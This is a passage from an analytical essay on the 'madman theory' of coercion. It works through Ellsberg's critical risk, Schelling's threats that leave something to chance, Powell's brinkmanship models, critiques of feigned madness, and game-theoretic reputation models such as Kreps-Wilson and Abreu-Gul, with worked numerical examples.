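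Ellsberg devoted his lecture of 26 March to the last technique. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *"Madman Theory" in War* says the lecture covered Hitler's strategic use of perceived irrationality and what that implied for the thermonuclear age. Ellsberg argued that when war would be very damaging, a blackmailer is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad" (quoted in McManus).

A blackmailer can be convincingly mad by being unpredictable, so that the victim believes the blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything". If the victim would lose 20 by complying, a 1 percent risk of punishment is enough to compel compliance only if the punishment is worse than a loss of 2,000.

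The other way is to seem to have abnormal payoffs, such as indifference to the cost of war or unwillingness to accept anything less than total victory. The victim can then be nearly certain that the blackmailer will punish defiance. This overlaps with making the victim unsure what would be rational, because in both cases the victim suspects that the blackmailer's payoffs are not what they seem. People call the blackmailer mad only when the suspected payoffs are strange enough.

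Ellsberg later said he had never thought the strategy would appeal to an American leader or be "remotely advisable under any circumstances". He told McManus in an email that he had meant to warn Americans how their adversaries might behave. According to the American Mathematical Society, he had repeated two of the lectures in Henry Kissinger's seminar at Harvard. Kissinger later became Nixon's national security adviser, but Ellsberg did not believe that his arguments had influenced Nixon.

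A letter he wrote at the time, published in The Harvard Crimson as *Berlin Revisited*, partly supports his account. He complained that the newspaper had made one lecture sound like a commentary on the news, and insisted that all six were abstract analyses of threats and bargaining. He probably wasn't recommending madness to Washington, then. But the letter doesn't show that he intended a warning, and an abstract analysis is equally useful to anyone who wants to practise blackmail.

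### How weakness can help a bargainer

Schelling cited two of Ellsberg's lectures as signs of progress in the theory of deterrence, but he approached irrationality differently. He treated rationality as a collection of attributes rather than a single scale. These attributes include having consistent values, calculating correctly, receiving messages and controlling one's own agents. Schelling argued that someone can lack any one of them and keep the rest, and that in some conflicts he will be better off without it.

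A threat works only on someone who can hear it and do what it demands, so there is no reason to threaten someone who can't. Schelling suggested several ways to escape extortion on this principle, including getting one's assets legally impounded and breaking the hand one uses to sign cheques. He saw the same logic in an old English law that made it a serious crime to buy off pirates on the coast. The secret ballot similarly protects voters, because they can't prove to a bully that they voted as he demanded.

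Some incapacities also help a person make threats of his own. Schelling thought a man who comes to the door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. He said he had heard that patients in mental hospitals seemed to cultivate a careless attitude to injury, by instinct or on purpose, because it made them harder to discipline and better able to coerce others. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he returned to the mental patients, added an anarchist fanatic, and wrote that being "fully rational, cool-headed, and in control of oneself" does not always help in deterrence.

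Schelling saw these as cases of a more general tactic, "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Two people haggling over a price may both know that each would accept a worse price rather than lose the deal. Neither can then get his price by insisting on it, because the other knows he could back down. If one of them makes it impossible for himself to back down, the other has to choose between conceding and getting nothing. A perfectly sane negotiator is in this position if his government has forbidden him to make concessions.

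The United States tried to put itself in the same position in Europe. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026) reprints a passage from *Arms and Influence* in which Schelling says that nobody doubted federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. The American government stationed soldiers in Europe as a "trip wire", meant to convince the Soviet Union that an attack there would bring the United States into the war whether it wanted to fight or not.

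### The threat that leaves something to chance

The trip wire could show that the United States would be in the war, but not that a president would choose to destroy the Soviet Union and lose his own cities. Schelling argued that the president might not have to make that choice, because a threat can work even if nobody would deliberately carry it out, as long as defying it starts a process that might end in disaster. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

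Schelling started from the size of the threat. He showed that if the target gets 1 for defying the threat unpunished, 0 for complying and −X for being punished, the probability of punishment must be greater than 1/(1 + X) to make him comply. This is Ellsberg's critical risk, with R, C and P equal to 1, 0 and −X. Ellsberg used it to measure how likely a victim must think punishment is before he gives in, and Schelling used it to work out the least risk a threatener needs to create.

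Creating more danger than necessary can be very expensive, because the threatener may have misjudged his target. Return to the victim who would lose 20 by complying and 1,000 in a war, and whose critical risk is therefore 2 percent. The threatener gains 20 if the victim complies, gets 0 if he resists and no war follows, and loses 1,000 if there is a war. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this victim will not comply whatever the threat. The threatener can expect:

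- from a threat of certain war, 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000, which is −82;
- from a threat of a 3 percent risk of war, 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.03 × 1,000, which is +15.

Any risk between 2 and 18 percent is large enough to make an ordinary victim give in and small enough for the threat to be worth making. A sane leader could therefore have good reason to threaten a small risk of war when threatening certain war would be foolish. Schelling pointed out that this calculation assumes a fixed chance of failure. If some targets tolerate more risk than others, a larger risk will persuade more of them, and the threatener has to weigh that against the extra danger.

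The threatener still has to make the victim believe in the 3 percent chance. Saying that he might go to war is not enough, because a sane leader with full control of the decision will choose not to fight. Schelling's solution was to put part of the decision outside the leader's control. The leader then threatens that he may or may not act, and that "even I can't be altogether sure".

He illustrated this with a driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver doesn't have to want to die, or seem to, because at that speed they might crash even if he is trying not to. The threat works because there are speeds at which a crash is possible but not certain. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to leave the road at sixty, the driver would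 never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would know it.

The driver can't make this threat without starting to carry it out. Both of them are in danger until the hitchhiker gives up the gun and the car slows down, so the driver has to choose a speed he is willing to risk for that long.

Schelling thought an international crisis could create a danger of war without anyone deliberately escalating it. When tension rises, both sides put their forces on alert, which makes a false alarm or a frightened officer more likely to start a war. The Soviet Union might not expect the United States to retaliate deliberately for a minor act of aggression, but it could still fear that the alert would lead to war. American officials might put forces on alert for their own safety and create this threat without meaning to.

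Limited war has the same effect. Outnumbered Western troops in Europe might not have been able to stop a Soviet invasion, but by fighting they would have raised the risk of a general war that neither side wanted. If the Soviet Union had misjudged the West and attacked anyway, both sides would have faced that risk instead of immediate destruction, and the Soviet Union could still have reduced it by withdrawing.

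Unlike a bluff, a threat of this kind keeps its force if the target defies it and nothing happens. Schelling compared the Soviet leaders to someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette and still has no reason to think the game is safe. The comparison holds if the target knows the odds, as a roulette player does. But nobody knew the odds of an accidental war, so a government that had come through several crises unharmed could reasonably lower its estimate.

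The source of the chance is also hard to explain. If both governments can stop the crisis whenever they like, there is little risk for either to exploit. If they can't, deliberately starting a crisis is reckless. Schelling's threat works only if leaders keep enough control to end the danger once the other side gives way, but not enough to end it before then.

### Powell's models of brinkmanship

Brinkmanship is the practice of raising a shared risk of disaster until the other side backs down. The political scientist Robert Powell began building formal models of it in the late 1980s. In these models, two sides take turns choosing whether to quit or escalate. Each escalation carries some chance that events will get out of control and destroy both, though neither government chooses a general war. A state's resolve is the greatest risk it would accept to win, which has the same form as Ellsberg's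 critical risk.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, Country A would run a risk of up to 20 percent to win, and Country B up to 10 percent. The two take turns escalating, starting with B. The first step carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, the next 4 percent, and so on. If both keep going, B will eventually face a 14 percent step and quit. Knowing this, A will take the 12 percent step. B therefore gains nothing by taking the 10 percent step, since it would run the risk and still lose. The same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so B gives way at the start and there is no crisis.

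Crises happen in Powell's models because neither side knows how resolute the other is. State B may escalate in the hope that state A is less resolute. If A sees B escalate, it will think B is more likely to be resolute, because a timid B would probably have quit. A timid B can therefore escalate to appear resolute. The more resolute state doesn't always win, since it may overestimate its opponent's resolve and quit first. Two sane governments can therefore risk destruction over something neither would fight a nuclear war to get.

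In a 2015 article Powell added military power to the model. A state that commits more force to a limited conflict is more likely to win it, but may also raise the risk that it escalates out of control. The government has to decide how much extra risk a better chance of victory is worth.

These models are only as useful as the estimates that go into them, and Ellsberg had come to doubt that analysts could supply good ones. *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970) compares the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965. The Soviet Union could remove its missiles from Cuba without endangering its own survival. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, which reduced what the Soviet Union would lose by complying and so lowered the critical risk. His ultimatum was highly believable because Congress, the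 public and America's allies strongly supported him.

Ellsberg thought North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher. To use invented figures, if its leaders put the loss from giving up the war in the south at 80 and the loss from the threatened bombing at 100, the United States would have had to convince them that punishment was more than 80 percent likely. He thought they estimated the risk of punishment to be much lower than the Soviet leaders had, and that the United States could do very little to change either their critical risk or their estimate. Neither a 3 percent chance that the American president was mad nor a 3 percent chance of an accident would have closed the gap between the two. Ellsberg concluded that the models left out so much that their relevance to other crises was "both limited and suspect".

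### A risk in the leader or a risk in the situation

A 3 percent chance of disaster gives a victim the same reason to comply wherever it comes from, but the source determines what would remove his fear. If he fears that the leader threatening him is mad, learning from a reliable source that the leader is perfectly sane would be enough. That news would not reduce a fear based on bombers on alert and officers who might misread a radar screen, which would disappear only if he learned that both governments had complete control of their forces.

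History News Network connects Schelling's idea of uncertain retaliation with the advantage a player gains when his opponent finds him irrational and unpredictable. Schelling made both arguments, but the threat from the driver with his foot on the accelerator doesn't depend on the hitchhiker thinking him irrational. The hitchhiker can know exactly what the driver wants and how he reasons, and still fear a crash at the next bend.

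The two kinds of risk can occur together. Schelling's list of ways an accidental war might begin includes somebody's "panic, madness, or mischief", so a leader with a violent temper could add to the danger of a crisis without being its only source. Abnormal payoffs can also give a leader an advantage in a contest of shared risk. If he would lose 20 by conceding and expects to lose only 25 in a nuclear war, his critical risk is 80 percent, and he can outlast almost any normal opponent. But two leaders with ordinary values can also compete this way, and one will usually give way before the other.

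Complying also does more to reduce a risk that comes from the situation than one that comes from a leader's madness, which may not go away when he gets what he wants. Schelling expected the danger of accidental war to rise when the Soviet Union put pressure on other countries and to fall when it stopped, so Soviet leaders could make themselves safer by backing down.

A leader who pretends to be mad doesn't have to run the 3 percent risk himself, since he knows he won't carry out the threat, and this gives his opponent a reason to doubt the performance. A leader who puts his bombers on alert shares the danger he creates, which could kill him but makes his threat more convincing. He also doesn't have to be a good actor. Schelling wrote that a sophisticated negotiator may find it difficult "to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man".

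## The case that seeming mad backfires

A leader who succeeds in seeming mad may still not get what he wants. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, argue that madman tactics usually fail, for three reasons. The target often misses the message, which they call the signalling problem. If it gets the message, it may not believe it, which is the credibility problem. If it does believe the leader is mad, it may see no point in giving in to him, which is the assurance problem. This last problem is the most awkward for a leader trying to seem mad, because it gets worse the more convincing he is.

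### Why give in to a madman?

Unless complying will keep him safe, a victim can't use Ellsberg's critical risk to decide when to comply, and a madman's promise of safety is hard to trust.

Suppose complying costs a victim 20, and punishment costs him 100 in all, whether or not he has complied. He loses nothing if he resists and gets away with it. He thinks resistance has a 50 percent chance of bringing punishment, so resisting is worth −50 to him. If complying made him safe, he would accept the loss of 20. But suppose he fears that the threatener may punish him anyway:

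- if he puts that chance at 10 percent, complying is worth 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−100), or −28, and he complies;
- if he puts it at 40 percent, complying is worth 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−100), or −52, and he resists.

The balance tips at 37.5 percent. He is equally afraid of defying the threatener in both cases.

The effect is stronger when the punishment is vast, which is also when seeming mad looked most useful. In the earlier example, with a punishment of 1,000, a 3 percent chance that the leader was mad was enough to make the victim comply. But if the victim also sees slightly more than a 1 percent chance that the leader will attack him even after he complies, resisting is the better choice. If a mad leader would attack no matter what, complying gains the victim nothing, however likely the leader is to be mad.

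The victim also has to think about the next demand. Suppose every concession of 20 has a 60 percent chance of leading to another demand of the same size. A victim who always gives in can then expect to lose 50 in total, the same as if he resisted once and settled the matter. Seitz and Talmadge point out that a leader who is extreme about everything becomes quite predictable, because his opponents expect more demands whatever they concede.

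A leader can avoid this problem by seeming mad about only one issue, as in McManus's example of a leader and a single province. Deterrence is also easier than compellence in this respect, because a target that simply refrains from attacking gives up nothing that would strengthen the leader in a later dispute.

Cautious advisers or a strong legislature might make a leader's promise to keep a bargain more believable too, but anyone who can hold him to it can probably also stop him from starting a war. In 2017, while Donald Trump was threatening North Korea, his defence secretary said in Seoul that war was not the American goal. Seitz and Talmadge think such remarks weakened the threat.

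A reputation for general madness therefore fails because of the assurance problem. A leader can overcome this problem if he seems mad only about a narrow set of issues and his demand has a clear end.

### What a frightened opponent can do instead

Ellsberg's victim can only comply or resist. A government can also arm itself, look for allies or, as Kahn warned, attack first.

Suppose a victim would lose 20 by complying with a threat and 100 if punished for resisting, but can spend 5 on defences that cut the chance of punishment to a fifth of what it was. If he thinks punishment is 5 percent likely without defences, he won't bother with them, because they would reduce his expected loss by only 4. If he thinks it is 50 percent likely, he expects to lose 50 by resisting without defences but only 15 by resisting with them, 5 for the defences and 10 for the remaining risk. That is less than the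 20 he would lose by complying, so the threatener has given him a reason to arm by seeming more likely to punish. Complying becomes the victim's best choice only if he thinks punishment is more than 75 percent likely without defences.

Seitz and Talmadge think Kim Jong Un probably reasoned similarly about Trump and saw nuclear weapons as a safer guarantee of his rule than any American promise. They admit that nobody can prove this.

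The threat may also frighten the threatener's allies. If he consults them, they may veto or weaken it, and if it is a bluff, more people will know. If he doesn't consult them, they may intervene later. In 1950 Harry Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea. Four days later the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, arrived in Washington uninvited, and Truman eventually promised not to use them without consulting Britain.

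Whether fear helps depends on why the opponent might fight. Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security* reports the economist Sandeep Baliga's view that games of escalation and games of deterrence need different responses, and that a leader should allow for not knowing which he is in. Fear may restrain an opponent who hopes for an easy conquest, but an opponent who is arming because he already feels threatened will arm faster. Baliga mostly rejects the madman theory and, drawing on Schelling, says consistent behaviour deters better.

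A defender of the tactic can point out that defences and alliances take time to build, so a small demand with a short deadline may succeed before the target has either. Kahn's remedy of protecting the threatener's forces makes a first strike against them less tempting. A weak target without allies may have no good alternative to complying.

A threatener with a weak target can usually get his way without acting mad. In Talmadge and Seitz's version of Chicken, the driver of the bigger car already has an advantage because a crash would do her less harm, so it is the driver of the smaller car who might gain from being too drunk to care. Talmadge and Seitz attribute the concessions Trump won from Britain to American economic strength rather than to his erratic behaviour.

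The risk of provoking an attack doesn't rule out seeming mad, but it is most serious for weaker countries, which also have the most use for the tactic. On McManus's account, the United States bombed Libya in 1986 and invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it saw their leaders as permanently mad. It was strong enough to attack them instead of conceding.

### If both sides do it

Seeming mad works best against an opponent who stays rational. According to a letter in Inference, a review of science and ideas, strategists who recommend feigning madness assume a reasonable adversary, but acting crazy may provoke crazy actions in return. Kahn had noticed the same difficulty when he asked what would happen if both drivers in a game of chicken threw out their steering wheels.

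In the earlier game of Chicken, a driver gets +1 for winning, −1 for swerving alone, −10 for a crash and 0 if both swerve. Suppose each driver has an independent 30 percent chance of locking his wheel so that he can't swerve, and otherwise swerves. They crash 9 percent of the time and average −0.9 each. The two sane drivers who chose at random in the ordinary equilibrium crashed 1 percent of the time and averaged −0.1. Deciding whether to lock the wheel is the same game of Chicken, with the same payoffs, played at an earlier stage.

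If two leaders both commit themselves so firmly that they can't back down, they risk disaster. Leaders who are only pretending to be mad can still back down, so they may avoid it. But each knows from his own bluff that the other may be bluffing too, which makes him less willing to give way.

The advice to seem mad gets worse as more leaders follow it, which is a decisive objection to it as general advice. The objection matters less to a leader whose opponent can't imitate him, and Kahn thought an alliance of democracies could not imitate such a leader.

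### A small risk, taken twenty times

A risk that is worth taking once may not be worth taking in every crisis. If each crisis carries a real 2 percent risk of war, and the risks are independent, the chance of war over twenty crises is about 33 percent (1 − 0.98^20). Over thirty-five crises, war is more likely than not.

In a passage from *On Escalation* that The New York Review of Books quoted in 1965, Kahn warned that war might become very likely if governments played Chicken "once too often". He thought that after a while the danger might seem less real to them than the gains and prestige they were competing for.

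Green made a broader version of the argument in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay that preceded his book *Deadly Logic* (1966). He argued that officials charged with protecting a country's military interests will usually find it rational to take any step that clearly promises a gain, even though the accumulated steps may destroy international order or end in nuclear war.

The sum applies only to real risk, however, and the tactic depends on the risk the target imagines. In the earlier example, the threatener ran a 3 percent risk of war only if the victim resisted, which happened one time in ten. His real risk was therefore 0.3 percent per crisis, or about 6 percent over twenty crises. A leader who is bluffing might run an even smaller risk.

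Bluffing has its own dangers. When Richard Nixon tried to alarm the Soviet Union with a nuclear alert in 1969, Strategic Air Command had to compromise some of its safety rules, and Seitz and Talmadge report a near-accident with a nuclear-armed B-52 bomber. A bluff also becomes less convincing with repetition, because each time a target defies a supposed madman and suffers nothing, it has better grounds for thinking him sane. This is a strong argument against feigning madness as a standing policy, but a much weaker one against trying it once when the stakes are exceptional.

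### Getting the message across

Governments misread each other even when they are trying to be clear. Seitz and Talmadge, citing work by the political scientist Robert Jervis, write that the sender of a signal tends to overestimate how well an adversary will understand it, and so may not notice when it fails. Soviet officials detected Nixon's alert but didn't know what it was for.

A leader who feigns madness has to make clear what he wants while keeping people unsure what he will do, and it is hard to do both. Talmadge and Seitz describe how Trump gave several reasons for his trade measures against Canada: low defence spending, weak enforcement against fentanyl smugglers and unfair trading practices. A Canadian government ready to give in would have had trouble working out what to concede.

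A target that understands the message may still dismiss it as an act. Leaders acquire their reputations early in office, according to Seitz and Talmadge, so a politician known to be shrewd can't suddenly pass for a madman. Nuclear threats are especially hard to make credible this way. In Schelling's account, a leader only has to convince an opponent that events might get out of control, but a leader who relies on seeming mad also has to convince the opponent that he himself might deliberately start a war while events are still under control.

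Fortune argues that seeming mad works only if it is unusual. Nixon could look dangerous because the American government normally looked orderly, but if a government is always unpredictable, adversaries may stop treating its behavior as a signal.

Announcing the strategy makes it even less likely to work. Trump reportedly urged his staff to portray him as a "crazy guy". An opponent who learns of such an instruction has evidence that the leader is calculating how he appears. Scott Bessent gave opponents similar evidence when he explained Trump's tariffs as an idea from game theory.

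Ellsberg's arithmetic offers a possible reply to these objections, because the target doesn't have to be convinced that the leader is mad. When the punishment is vast, a target that is almost sure the leader is acting can still do better to comply. Even a leaked plan to seem mad may leave enough doubt, since a reckless leader can also make plans. *Madman or Mad Genius* argues that researchers have underestimated the tactic's benefits abroad, though it also describes serious obstacles at home.

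The reply works only if the target is almost certain that it will be safe once it complies, and a target that can't tell what the leader wants can't be certain of that. So a muddled message can ruin the tactic even when the target is frightened enough. An announcement ruins it completely only if it removes all doubt about the leader's sanity, which few announcements could do.

### What the theory takes for granted

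Other critics objected to how the strategists reasoned about war. Zagare (2017) recalls in *Explaining the Long Peace* that there was a backlash when game theory became popular among strategists and scholars of international relations. Some traditional scholars disliked seeing anyone treat war as a game, and several leading game theorists also objected.

The mathematical biologist Anatol Rapoport criticised nuclear strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). According to a 1970 summary in The New York Review of Books, he believed that their apparent rationality concealed false assumptions. They had treated the Cold War as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses, and had assumed that each side cared nothing for what happened to the other. He also thought that a kind of rationality that ignored human feeling about mass killing was fatally flawed.

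The charge that strategists treated war as a zero-sum game doesn't fit the theory of strategic irrationality. In Chicken, both drivers lose if they crash, and threatening a crash would be pointless if they didn't. Green, who had little sympathy for the strategists, acknowledged that they all agreed war was not a zero-sum game.

Rapoport's work on cooperation raises a more serious problem for a leader who wants to seem mad. He studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players gain if they cooperate but each can gain more by betraying a partner who cooperates. Pairs of students played 300 rounds for money, and by the end more than half of the pairs of men had settled into cooperating. Rapoport also developed Tit for Tat, a strategy that won two computer tournaments, as Erika Simpson notes. A player who uses it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last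 move. The other player can soon learn that cooperation will be returned and betrayal punished. Nobody can learn this about a player whose moves seem unrelated to anyone else's. A leader who seems mad may therefore win a concession but miss the gains that come from cooperating over a long relationship.

Green accused the strategists of presenting political opinions as science. To apply game theory to a real conflict, he argued, they would have to put numbers on what each side valued and have a complete psychological and economic profile of the opponent, which none of them had. This criticism applies directly to Ellsberg's critical risk, and Ellsberg came to share much of it.

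Green also questioned Schelling's evidence that opponents can reach an understanding without talking. In one experiment, Schelling asked pairs of people to divide $100 into two piles without communicating. They got their shares only if their divisions matched, which they often did. Green pointed out that the participants came from the same culture, played for tiny or imaginary stakes and had no quarrel with each other. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had produced something like real hostility in similar experiments and tentatively drawn nearly opposite conclusions. If hostile people struggle to coordinate even in a laboratory, a leader has little reason to expect a rival government to interpret his feigned madness exactly as he intends.

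Green's main doubt was about the officials who would have to carry out deterrence. He wrote that the theory requires most decision-makers in all the major nuclear powers to act rationally "toward the specific ends of a deterrence policy and no other ends". He considered this a heroic assumption, given the pressures of the Cold War and ordinary human frailty. Seeming mad depends on this assumption even more than ordinary deterrence does, because the target has to stay calm and calculating while believing its opponent may be mad.

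The research company NSI, citing earlier work by Zagare, sees a contradiction in classical deterrence theory, which assumes that the same players are rational when being deterred and irrational when deterring others. That is a fair criticism of anyone who expects both governments to be perfectly rational and certain to carry out ruinous threats. Ellsberg avoids the contradiction because his argument requires only that the victim is rational and sees some chance that the threatener is not.

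Jervis thought that nuclear weapons made much of this manoeuvring unnecessary. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he argued that once each superpower could absorb an attack and still destroy the other, neither could win a war and both had strong reasons to be cautious. In his view, the danger that any serious fighting might get out of control protected the existing order without anyone having to act recklessly. If Jervis was right, seeming mad does little for governments that only want to preserve that order and is mainly useful to those that want to change it.

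Edward Rhodes (1988) argued in *Nuclear weapons and credibility* that deterrence already depends on the chance of irrational retaliation. He drew on research into how severe stress distorts decisions, and on research into military command, which suggested that leaders might lose control of their nuclear forces in a major war as explosions destroyed radars and radio links. A country might therefore retaliate when retaliation no longer served any purpose, even if nobody in its government had pretended to be mad.

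Rhodes's argument supports the idea that irrationality can deter, but it also makes acting mad look less useful. Suppose a target's critical risk is 2 percent, and it already sees a 3 percent chance of irrational retaliation because communications might fail and officials might panic. A leader who raises this to 5 percent by acting mad gains nothing, since the target would have complied anyway, and he gives it more reason to arm or strike first. Acting mad can help him only if the existing chance is too low, perhaps because his demand is large. Even then, it has to increase the target's fear of defying him much more than its fear of what he will do if it complies.

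## When a sane actor can profit from a reputation for madness

In the early 1980s, economists found that a sane player can profit from imitating a crazy one even when everybody knows his motive for doing so. This is surprising because an opponent who knows that feigning madness can help has good reason to ignore the act. If any shrewd leader would rant and threaten, that behavior is weak evidence of madness.

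### What an opponent learns from a mad act

These economists used games of incomplete information, in which at least one player doesn't know what another wants or how he will behave. Such games usually assume that chance picks that other player's type, with odds everyone knows, and that only he learns the result. Here he is either sane or a crazy type who always fights or never concedes, whatever the consequences. The others start from the known odds that he is crazy and revise their estimate as they watch him.

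Suppose that 100 leaders in every 1,000 are crazy and always fight when challenged. What a fight tells an observer depends on what the other 900 do:

- If sane leaders never fight, anyone who fights must be crazy.
- If a third of them fight, 400 leaders fight in all and 100 of those are crazy, so seeing a leader fight raises the belief that he is crazy from 10 to 25 percent.
- If they all fight, a fight proves nothing and the belief stays at 10 percent.

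Imitation is therefore self-limiting, because the more often sane leaders fight, the less fighting adds to any one leader's reputation for madness. But as long as crazy leaders always fight, fighting never makes a leader look saner.

### Ten challenges

The economist Reinhard Selten had posed the problem as a puzzle about a chain store that faces one new competitor after another. In the version below, a defender faces a series of challengers, each of whom can stay out or enter. If a challenger enters, the defender either gives way or fights.

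| | Challenger gets | Sane defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenger stays out** | 0 | 2 |
| **Challenger enters, defender gives way** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Challenger enters, defender fights** | −0.5 | −1 |

A challenger does better to stay out if he thinks the chance of a fight is above 50 percent, which is his critical risk in Ellsberg's sense. Selten showed that the defender never fights anyone if everyone is certain that he is sane, although common sense suggests that he should fight the first few challengers to frighten off the rest. The defender will give way to the last challenger because there is nobody left to impress. The last challenger will therefore enter whatever happened before, so fighting the one before him achieves nothing. The same reasoning applies to each earlier challenger, back to the first.

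Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that even a very small doubt about the defender's sanity overturns this result. They supposed that he might be crazy, meaning that he prefers fighting to giving way. For example, two challengers might remain, both of whom think there is a 30 percent chance that he is crazy. If a sane defender always fought the first challenger, the second would learn nothing from the fight and would enter anyway. But a sane defender would not always give way either, because a single fight would then convince the second challenger that he was crazy, which would make fighting worthwhile. In the solution, a sane defender fights the first challenger with probability 3/7. A fight then raises the second challenger's belief that he is crazy to 50 percent, the point at which the challenger is indifferent between entering and staying out.

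The first of the two challengers now faces a 30 percent chance of meeting a crazy defender and a 30 percent chance of meeting a sane one who fights anyway. The total chance of a fight is 60 percent, so he stays out, although a 30 percent chance of madness alone would not have deterred him.

With two challengers left, any belief above 25 percent deters the next one. Each extra challenger halves the figure:

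| Challenges still to come | Belief in a crazy defender that deters the next challenger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.1% |

The last figure is 0.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. With ten challenges to come, a belief of one in a thousand is just enough to keep the first challenger out.

That small doubt about the defender's sanity does not deter the second challenger. With only nine challenges left, he would stay out only if he put the chance that the defender is mad at 0.2 percent or more. No fight has occurred to raise his estimate, so he enters. The same doubt deters far more challengers in a longer series. With a hundred challengers, the first 91 stay out, and a sane defender would certainly have fought any of the first 90 had they entered. The ninety-second sees only a 26 percent chance of a fight and enters. From then on a sane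 defender sometimes fights and sometimes gives way, and if he has held out until the last challenger, he gives way then.

Challengers can't easily expose the bluff by testing it repeatedly. A challenger enters only if he thinks the chance of a fight is 50 percent or less, so each fight at least doubles the believed probability that the defender is crazy. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, nine fights are enough to raise it above 50 percent.

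*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches much the same result with a different assumption about what rivals are uncertain of. In this model, fighting is always less profitable for the established firm than sharing the market, but its rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, either always fighting or always sharing. The firm fights early entrants and becomes willing to share only as the series of possible entrants nears its end. Some entrants may be so eager that they enter even when they expect a fight. A reputation is worth more the longer the series is and the more the firm cares about the future.

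The risk of war in these models is low while many challenges remain, because challengers stay away. Milgrom and Roberts found that as doubt about the defender's sanity shrinks toward zero, the chance of any fight also shrinks to zero, yet the threat still deters. But the defender can't be bluffing, because even a sane defender has to fight an early challenger who enters by mistake.

The defender also has to stand firm every time he is challenged. Kreps and Wilson assumed that giving way once proves he is sane and that nothing he does later can repair his reputation. They accepted that this assumption favours their result, since a reputation is more powerful when it is easy to destroy.

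Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that a reputation for madness can work even if every challenger knows that the defender is sane, provided that each is unsure whether the others know it. A challenger may then expect the defender to fight in order to deter the others. A government could therefore have excellent intelligence that a foreign leader is feigning madness and still have reason to avoid testing him.

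### When either side may be crazy

Kreps and Wilson also considered a game in which the challenger, like the defender, has a reputation to protect. A single challenger keeps coming back, and he may be the type that enters no matter what. Both sides then have a reason to look crazy, and the game becomes a version of Chicken in which each keeps fighting in the hope that the other is about to give in. They may fight even when it is almost certain at the start that fighting will hurt both of them in the short run.

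Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, applied the idea to bargaining. Two players have to divide a prize, and both lose by waiting. Each may be an obstinate type who never accepts less than a fixed share, and the two shares add up to more than the whole prize. A sane player can imitate the obstinate type or concede. Once he shows that he is sane, he soon accepts the other's demand, so the contest becomes a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to concede.

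Suppose two players are dividing a prize of 100 that loses 5 percent of its value with each month of delay. An obstinate player demands 60, and each side thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the other is obstinate. A player who concedes now gets 40. If he waits a month, he loses 5 percent of that, or 2, but if the other side concedes first he gets 60, which is 20 more. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other side has at least about a 10 percent chance of conceding in that month, and in equilibrium each side concedes at that rate. Half of these contests end within three and a half months, but about one in eleven lasts more than a year.

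A sane player can expect 40, the same as if he had conceded on the first day and 10 less than from an even split. Delay destroys a fifth of the prize, even though there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that both players are obstinate and so never agree. If obstinate types demand 80 instead of 60, each sane player expects only 20.

The harm from waiting could also come from the risk of war. Suppose each month of the crisis carries a 5 percent risk of a war that leaves both sides with nothing, a shared risk like the one in Powell's models of brinkmanship. The arithmetic is the same, with a 20 percent chance of war in place of the lost fifth of the prize. A real nuclear war would be far worse than losing the thing in dispute, so sane players would concede faster than this, but neither would gain from having joined the contest.

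The outcome changes when one player seems more likely to be mad than the other. If the first player's chance of being obstinate is 10 percent and the second's is still 1 percent, the second concedes immediately nine times in ten, and the first can expect 58. If the second player is known to be sane, he always concedes immediately, even if there is only a tiny chance that the first is obstinate. Being more patient than the opponent gives a similar advantage. So a leader gains from looking a little mad only if he looks madder or is more patient than his opponent.

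Abreu and Gul also found that the waste disappears as the chance of obstinacy on both sides goes to zero, if the players can imitate types with a wide range of demands. A sane player then does best to imitate a type that demands only slightly less than his bargaining strength would bring him. If there is only a single greedy type to imitate, as in the example, the waste remains however small that chance becomes. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) reproduced the model in a laboratory in *Bargaining and reputation*, and their subjects did imitate the obstinate types.

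### Wars between sane leaders

In *War with Crazy Types*, Acharya and Grillo (2015) applied this kind of reasoning to a crisis that can end in war. In their introductory example, Country A chooses between peace and attack. If it attacks, Country B surrenders or retaliates. If B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. A crazy A always attacks and always chooses total war, while a sane A would choose the armistice. Both countries know that B is sane.

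When A is somewhat stronger than B, peace gives A 2 and B 3, B's surrender gives them 3 and 1, an armistice gives them 1.9 and 1.1, and total war gives both 0. If B were sure that A was sane, it would retaliate against any attack, because an armistice is better for B than surrender. A would foresee this and stay at peace. But B gains only 0.1 by retaliating against a sane attacker, and it loses 1 by retaliating against a crazy one, because that leads to total war. B therefore retaliates only if it is at least 91 percent sure that the attacker is sane.

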